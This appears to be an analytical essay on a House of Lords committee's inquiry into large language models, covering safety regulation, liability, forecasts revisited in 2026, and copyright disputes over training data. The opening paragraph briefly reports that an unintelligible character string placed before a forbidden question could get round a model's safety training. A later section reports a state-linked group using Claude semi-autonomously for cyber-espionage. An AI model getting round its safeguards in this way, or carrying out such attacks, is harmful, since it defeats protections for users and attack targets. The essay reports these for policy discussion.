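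Russell favoured a stricter approach, comparing AI with nuclear power, where an operator cannot build a plant without showing that its design is safe enough. His group had found that placing an unintelligible string of characters before a forbidden question could get round a model's safety training. He concluded that developers were adding safety to finished systems when they should have been designing safe systems from the start. The committee partly adopted this argument, asking the Institute for ways to encourage systems that are safe by design, but it did not require developers to prove safety before release.

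Good safety tests for AI did not exist yet. McLean said there was nothing equivalent to even the first stage of a medical trial. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023) called for urgent government investment in a Centre for AI Evaluation. The committee gave the job of evaluating AI to the AI Safety Institute instead.

The demand for tests is compatible with the call to rebalance. Ministers can give officials a power to recall models without making safety their main public message, and tests for cyber or biological capability address dangers the committee considered plausible. The committee also argued that the two aims helped each other. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai had told it that people learn many of the skills needed for safety work by building commercial models.

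The committee gave the Institute responsibility for warning indicators, model tracking, societal harms and the design of the tests, but this work would be hard to staff because few specialists were willing to accept government pay. The committee was also inconsistent about existential risk. Its summary called concerns about the risk "exaggerated", while the relevant chapter said there was no consensus about its long-term likelihood and accepted a "remote chance". The tests are more consistent with the chapter than with the summary.

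Donelan replied in April 2024 that voluntary measures were useful for now, but that "some binding measures will ultimately be required". She said the government would not "rush to regulate" before it understood the risks and how to reduce them. The Institute was building its own capacity to evaluate models, she said, and she pointed to an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. She gave no date for the assessment of warning signs that the committee had wanted immediately. The headline of the House of Lords' *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report* was a call for more action on copyright and market competition and did not mention tests.

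The Labour government elected in July 2024 said in its first King's Speech that it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models. There is no sign that Parliament had passed such a law by December 2026, so the powers to suspend or recall models appear to remain a proposal. Developers still make many safety decisions themselves. OpenAI, for example, decides under its own Preparedness Framework which dangerous capabilities to test for and what safeguards a model needs before release. The committee wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous release without the developer's agreement.

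The Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, made some progress on measurement in May 2024, when it released Inspect, free software that lets researchers run the same tests on different models. Inspect makes it easier for one team to repeat another's work, a habit that McLean had said the field lacked in 2023. Shared software alone does not provide the warning signs of catastrophe that the committee had asked for.

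### Who is responsible for harm

Zoë Webster, director of data and AI solutions at BT, told the committee that businesses that adapt another firm's model often "get forgotten". Such a business might find that the model it chose treats some customers unfairly because of its training data, but only the developer knows how the model was built. Webster feared that businesses would be blamed for models when they had "no idea" what data developers had used or how they had tested them. She said this was already making companies slower to adopt AI. A taxi firm does not need to understand exactly how its cars work, she said, because the manufacturer assures it that they are safe within certain limits. She wanted model suppliers to provide similar information.

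Microsoft made the opposite complaint, that a developer has little idea what thousands of customers will do with a model and so cannot reduce the risks of every use. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI start-ups, said he could think of no other industry that made a technology's developer liable for everything people later did with it. A demand for unlimited liability insurance could destroy a young company. Each witness wanted someone else to carry more of the risk, but BT and Microsoft were both right about what information they lacked. This favours dividing responsibility according to what each company knows and controls. IBM's Peter Waggett also thought neither developers nor deployers should be immune.

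John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, compared LLMs with aircraft, for which the manufacturer is ultimately liable unless the customer has made a mistake, for example in maintenance. He thought the comparison was inexact because another company may change a model before selling it on. He suggested asking the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law in England and Wales, to look at these changes. In paragraph 209 the committee adopted his proposal for a Law Commission review and extended it to everyone who builds, adapts or uses an LLM, including open-access models. McDermid's influence is easier to see here than in most of the report.

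The government accepted much of BT's case. Donelan wrote that businesses might be "on the hook" for risks they could not fully understand, and that existing law could make it hard to hold developers to account. She said legal experts were reviewing liability for the most capable models, but did not agree to refer the matter to the Law Commission. She promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024, but the government changed at the general election before then. In 2025 the Law Commission announced a review of product liability that covers AI. Until it leads to new law, someone harmed by an AI system will generally have to rely on existing rules on contracts, negligence, defective products, discrimination or data protection.

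### The forecasts in December 2026

The committee's three-year forecast period ends in February 2027, so most of its short-term predictions can soon be checked. Its forecast that AI might automate some model development was correct. Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had improved part of the software for training Gemini and cut the training time by 1 per cent.

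Epoch's cost estimate is harder to check, because developers seldom publish what a single model cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that some models then in training cost about $1 billion, which is within Epoch's range but is a round figure. A shortage of good public text has not stopped models from improving, though this does not show how much text was left. Hogarth's forecast about compute runs until 2033.

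Cyber-attacks have gone beyond the small gains Anley described. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The model did most of the work, and people intervened only at a few important decisions. The committee had listed agents that carry out sophisticated attacks semi-autonomously as a possible route to catastrophe, and said research suggested they did not yet exist, but that capability arrived within three years. The campaign was not a catastrophe on the committee's scale, so its judgement about the amount of harm still stands.

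The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory and found that help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of the tasks. The models they tested are now old. Anthropic was more cautious about Claude Opus 4, a model from the same period. It released the model in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. No LLM is known to have caused a catastrophe of the size the committee defined.

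The committee hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as people understood the technology better. Some prominent researchers remain worried. Bengio, whom Hogarth had named in 2023 as a member of the taskforce's advisory board, continued to warn publicly that people could lose control of advanced AI. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. His warnings are predictions, and nobody can fully test the committee's own ten-year judgement before 2034.

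## Evidence on copyright and training data

The committee took a side on copyright, which its call for evidence had not asked about, but tried to stay between the two camps on open models and catastrophic risk. In the summary of its report, it expressed "even deeper concerns" about ministers' commitment to fair play over copyright than about regulatory capture. It used "rightsholders" as shorthand for critics of unlicensed training, while accepting that AI developers own copyrights too.

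### The law on text and data mining

Copyright arises automatically when someone creates an original work, such as a book, a news article, a photograph or a piece of software. Copying all or a substantial part of the work without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. Anyone may use the ideas in a work, because copyright covers only the way the author expressed them.

Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large collections of works, and it usually requires copying them. Two exceptions in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 are relevant to it, and both appear in *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report on a later inquiry. Section 29A lets people copy works for mining if they have lawful access and are doing non-commercial research. Section 28A allows certain temporary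 copies made as part of a technological process.

Before the LLM inquiry opened, the committee had already opposed the copyright policy that developers preferred. In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government agency for patents and copyright, proposed a copyright exception allowing text and data mining for any purpose, including commercial ones. The committee criticised the plan in January 2023 for undercutting the creative industries' business models, and that April the government said it would no longer pursue a "broad copyright exception". The IPO convened a working group of AI developers and rights holders to write a voluntary code by the summer.

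### Where copying happens

Developers first collect text, often with crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and save what they find. They then remove duplicates and errors and convert the text into tokens, the short sequences that a model processes. This preparation usually produces several copies, some of which last only briefly. Training then sets the model's weights to capture patterns in the tokens. Models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them, though the finished model does not store the collection of training texts. A chatbot may also fetch new articles when a user asks a question, which can involve more copying.

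Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, told the committee on 7 November 2023 that developers infringed copyright when they collected, stored and handled material. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property academic at Brunel University London, agreed that several of these steps needed a licence. She wrote that the Act covers "storing the work in any medium by electronic means".

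The main legal defence was that the copies were temporary. Under section 28A, a temporary copy must have no economic significance of its own, but the original work can be commercially valuable. Conway applied a slightly different test. He thought the defence failed because the original work had to have no economic value, and he was representing a £7 billion industry. The other conditions are harder for developers to meet. The copy must be transient or incidental, it must be an essential part of the process, and its only purpose must be to enable a lawful use. A dataset that a company cleans, stores and uses to train several models is hardly transient. Bosher considered the exception too narrow to cover LLMs, and on this point the rightsholders had the stronger argument.

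At a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing, Baroness Harding asked whether a model was reading works or copying them. Bosher disliked the comparison, saying that people read a novel to enjoy the story, while a developer reproduces it to build a business. In her view, the purpose of the copying mattered, not the method. This explains the purpose of copyright well but infringement less well, since copying a whole book without permission can infringe whatever the motive. Her simpler point, that the machine makes a reproduction and a human reader does not, was stronger.

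### OpenAI's "impossible"

The committee asked OpenAI how it used copyrighted works and what options existed for building models without them. In its reply of 5 December, OpenAI listed three sources of training data: publicly available information on the internet, material licensed from third parties, and information from users and human trainers. It said that because copyright covers "virtually every sort of human expression", including blog posts, forum posts, scraps of code and government documents, it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models ...". It added that a model trained only on books and drawings from more than a century ago might be an interesting experiment but would not meet modern needs.

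This was a reasonable answer to the question, but it did not show that developers had to use the works without permission, because licensed material is also copyrighted and OpenAI had just said that it bought some. OpenAI separately said it believed that "copyright law does not forbid training", but did not name any country's law or explain which exception it relied on. It also said there was still work to do to support creators. The Society of Authors agreed with OpenAI about the facts but concluded that developers should pay for creators' work, because AI systems "would simply collapse" without it.

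The Telegraph and the Guardian reported OpenAI's submission in early January 2024, less than two weeks after the New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in the United States. The Guardian put "impossible" in its headline, and critics such as the AI researcher Gary Marcus took the word as an admission that OpenAI's business depended on not paying for copyrighted works. That reading went further than the text, which also described licensing deals, but OpenAI had encouraged it by combining its need for copyrighted works and its claimed right to use them in one argument. When the committee's report came out, *Copyright, news and gen AI* (Tobitt, 2024) focused on OpenAI's legal claim and its opt-out for publishers.

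### The other developers

Microsoft wrote that mining "publicly available and legally accessed works should not require a licence" and was not infringement. It cited the principle that nobody can own ideas, and said that everyone should have the right to read, learn from and understand published works. But rightsholders were objecting to the copies that developers make to extract those ideas. UK law's exception for mining also covered only non-commercial uses. The government proposed a wider exception in 2022, which it would have had little reason to do if commercial mining had needed no permission.

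Google, Amazon and Meta had told an earlier hearing that they complied with intellectual property law. Richard Mollet of RELX, which publishes scientific and legal information, suggested that they might have meant American law. Stability AI said that "fair use", a flexible American defence, protected its activities. It also warned that a duty to obtain licences before mining data would "stifle AI development" and push it to more permissive countries. The committee's later report compared the rules in five jurisdictions.

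| Jurisdiction | Mining for commercial purposes |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No specific exception |
| European Union | Allowed for lawfully accessible works unless the rightsholder has reserved its rights |
| Japan | Broadly allowed, particularly where the purpose is not to enjoy the work itself |
| Singapore | Allowed for computational data analysis |
| United States | Judged case by case under fair use |

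Stability AI's warning was credible. Camrose told the committee that anyone who wanted to infringe copyright could quite easily train a model abroad. Bosher disputed the more general claim that copyright held back innovation. She said many technology firms had not chosen the broadest option in the IPO's earlier consultation, which suggested that they did not see copyright as a barrier. This is weak evidence, because a company may ask for less than it wants if it thinks a smaller request is more likely to succeed.

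Meta, Stability AI and Microsoft also argued that restricting data would produce worse or more biased models. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind accepted that complaints would be "very valid" if a model reproduced works directly, and said his company tried to prevent this.

### What publishers wanted

The news publishers were most worried about losing readers to products built from their own reporting. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, said developers used its journalism to train models and to check their answers, and that the results "could make it impossible to produce independent, commercially funded journalism". Guardian Media Group described a "one sided bargain" that would discourage people from publishing on the open web. The Financial Times said developers had ignored legal ways to obtain its articles. It asked ministers to state that training required a licence, which would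 strengthen its position in negotiations.

Conway's most specific accusation was that developers had fed their models Books3, a database of about 120,000 pirated titles. Later US litigation supported the complaint about piracy. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim over books it had taken from unauthorised online libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

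RELX was a useful witness because it owned scientific journals and legal databases and had also used AI in its products for about 20 years. Mollet said copyright gave companies a reason to pay for accurate, peer-reviewed data, and that AI would produce rubbish without such data. RELX's success shows that a company that already owns a large archive can build AI while respecting copyright, but it is weaker evidence that a start-up without an archive could do the same.

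Mollet, Conway and Bosher appeared on the same panel, along with a data protection lawyer who declined to comment on copyright. Lord Kamall remarked on the consensus among the three. Developers gave their views at other sessions, so members never heard the two sides answer each other on the details of copying. Bosher's agreement with the publishers probably carried weight because she was the only one of the three with no stake in selling licences.

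### Opt-outs, licences and records

Under an opt-out, developers may use a work unless its owner objects. OpenAI, Stability AI, Google DeepMind and the German developer Aleph Alpha favoured this approach, and Mollet said the EU's version "operates tolerably well". OpenAI let websites block its crawler, GPTBot. Sites usually do this through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit.

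Getty Images objected that copyright normally requires permission in advance, and called opt-outs an "ask for forgiveness later" system. Publishers' Licensing Services added that a model cannot easily unlearn what it has already learned. According to Tobitt, Guardian Media Group found that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was scraping British news sites with a crawler that would obey robots.txt, but ByteDance had not published the code that sites needed to block it. Even when an owner can block a crawler on its own site, the block does not cover copies of its work elsewhere.

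DMG Media objected that Google ran several crawlers without making clear which ones served search, AI or both. A publisher that blocked the wrong one could lose its readers from search. DMG feared that Google would use its dominance in search to overtake OpenAI in AI. Google had introduced a control called Google-Extended in September 2023, and later told a parliamentary committee that it let sites refuse to help train its Gemini models. Press Gazette reported Google's assurance that sites could do so and stay in search, but the company would not comment on AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. DMG's complaint therefore remained at least partly valid.

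Lord Black, a Telegraph executive, later cited publishers' behaviour as evidence against opt-outs. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries* (2025), he said more than 40 per cent of the top 100 English-language news websites blocked no AI crawlers, even though they had the knowledge and money to do so. He argued that small publishers would stand no chance. The figure is ambiguous because some large sites may allow crawlers in the hope of gaining traffic or a deal.

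The Copyright Licensing Agency said collective licences, which cover many owners' works at once, already offered a practical way to license training data. The IP Federation thought licensing "not feasible for large scale AI". Both can be right, because a developer can negotiate with newspapers, record companies and book publishers but would struggle to find and pay the author of every forum post. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted that some content businesses reportedly offered access to trillions of words, and accepted that reaching the necessary scale might be hard.

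The parties also addressed different questions about tracing. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said it was technically impossible to trace a word or sentence in a model's output to a few sources. Rightsholders mostly had a simpler question, whether their works were in the training data. A developer can keep a list of the books it copied even if it cannot say which one produced a sentence. Google DeepMind called such schemes technically "challenging". PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, replied that companies that had designed a product on this scale should have built record-keeping into it from the start. That is a fair demand for works that developers have yet to collect, but reconstructing the contents of old datasets would be much harder.

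### From requests to recommendations

Several recommendations closely follow these submissions. The committee reported DMG Media's complaint about crawlers in paragraph 251, and in paragraph 252 it asked developers to make clear whether their crawlers were collecting data for AI training or for other purposes. It said this would reduce the risk of large firms "exploiting adjacent market dominance", a more general version of DMG's argument about Google. Of the copyright requests, this is the clearest case of a submission shaping a recommendation, because the committee adopted both the remedy and the unusual reason for it.

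RELX asked for records that rightsholders could inspect, and Conway asked for a searchable repository. The British Copyright Council wanted the IPO to have power to oversee and enforce copyright in AI models. In paragraph 259, the committee said the IPO's code should include a way for rightsholders to check training data, but it did not recommend an enforcement role for the IPO. Because the code was voluntary, this check would bind only the companies that signed it.

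Conway supported the talks over the code but wanted a "legislative handbrake" in case they failed. In paragraph 249 the committee told the government to set out options if there was no agreement by spring 2024, and to prepare to change the law if necessary. Camrose had already said he might consider legislation if the talks failed, so the idea was not Conway's alone, but the committee added the deadline.

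The committee also asked ministers to publish their view on whether the law protected rightsholders well enough, much as the Financial Times had requested. Camrose had been unable to give one and said the government was waiting for the courts. Rob Sherman of Meta thought the courts could take "a decade or more". The committee warned that judges might decide cases on narrow grounds, or that the parties might settle, while disputed practices became normal.

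The committee did not find that developers had broken the law, whose application it called complex. It said it was unfair for companies to profit from works "without permission or compensation", but it left open the choice that mattered most to both sides, which was whether developers must ask first (opt-in) or creators must opt out. In paragraph 252, it said the code should empower creators "whether on an opt-in or opt-out basis".

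### The code fails and the government consults

The talks ended in February 2024, almost as soon as the committee had reported, when ministers said the working group would not be able to agree an effective code. Two of the committee's recommendations could therefore no longer be carried out through the group. The UK government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024), published on 2 May, treated the law as disputed and did not say who was right. Stowell replied that the government's reluctance to act amounted to a "de facto endorsement" of tech firms' practices. That was harsh, given that the government said it was neutral, but delay did favour the companies already training on the material.

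The Labour government opened a new consultation on 17 December 2024. It offered four options:

- leave the law unchanged;
- require licences in all cases;
- create a broad exception for commercial mining;
- create an exception with an opt-out, and require developers to be more open about their data.

Ministers preferred the last option. The consultation received more than 11,500 responses, including 10,112 through an online survey. Of the survey respondents, 88 per cent wanted licences to be required in all cases and 3 per cent supported the ministers' preferred option. Respondents were self-selected and creators had organised a large campaign, so these figures are a poor guide to public opinion. They do show that the government had won little support among the groups it hoped to reconcile.

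Baroness Kidron, a film director and crossbench peer, meanwhile tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill so that developers would have to disclose the copyrighted works they used. More than 400 people from the creative industries signed a letter in support. AI founders and investors called the amendments a serious threat to the UK's prospects. Parliament passed the Act in 2025 without the amendments. As a compromise, the Act required the government to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI, both by 19 March 2026. The report had to cover technical controls, access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement.

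### Getty Images in court

Getty had sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The case might have settled whether training without a licence was lawful, but Getty withdrew that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). Camrose had described this problem in his remark about jurisdictions.

Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in infringing copies rather than making them. It argued that importing and distributing the model was unlawful if creating its weights in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument, holding that a model which does not store copies of the photographs is not an infringing copy. In December the judge let Getty appeal on the meaning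 of "infringing copy". According to Mondaq, she also made clear that the court had not ruled on the claim Getty withdrew.

Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, and no judgment appears to have been given by early December. Even a win would leave some copyright questions unanswered, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. The committee's 2024 warning has held up well. The leading British case was decided on a narrow point, Anthropic settled the largest American case, and no British court has decided whether commercial training in the UK needs a licence.

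### A firmer committee and an undecided government

The committee returned to the subject in a short inquiry with 21 witnesses and 29 written submissions. None of the 13 members from 2024 was still on it. The new members, chaired by Baroness Keeley, published a much firmer report on 6 March 2026, calling for legislation where their predecessors had hoped to rely on a voluntary code. They told the government to rule out a copyright exception with an opt-out, make transparency about training data a legal duty and build a market for licences. They also wanted new protection against digital replicas of performers and imitations of an artist's style.

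The new committee found only limited evidence that weaker copyright would greatly expand the UK's AI sector. It compared the creative industries' £124 billion contribution to the economy with AI's £11.8 billion. The comparison shows what the country could lose, but not how much either sector would gain or lose from a particular rule. The AI figure also excludes the benefit to other industries from using AI, which the government expects to be most of the total benefit.

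One technology witness told the inquiry that Google had an unfair advantage because it combined its search crawler with the one it used for AI. DMG Media made much the same complaint in its submission to the Lords as it did more than two years later to the Competition and Markets Authority, which could impose rules. In 2026 it asked the authority to make Google obtain publishers' express consent before using their content in its AI services.

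SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) records that the government laid its report and economic assessment before Parliament on 18 March 2026. Ministers no longer preferred the opt-out but had not chosen a replacement, and they promised a review of how creators could control their work online. Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government answered on 27 August that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of that review. This falls short of even the check on training data that the committee recommended in 2024.

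In a letter of 13 October (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026), Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, told the minister for creative industries that the government had yet to say what regulation it intended. She first asked which minister was now in charge of AI and copyright. She also asked when the government would publish the review and launch the consultation on digital replicas that it had planned for the summer.
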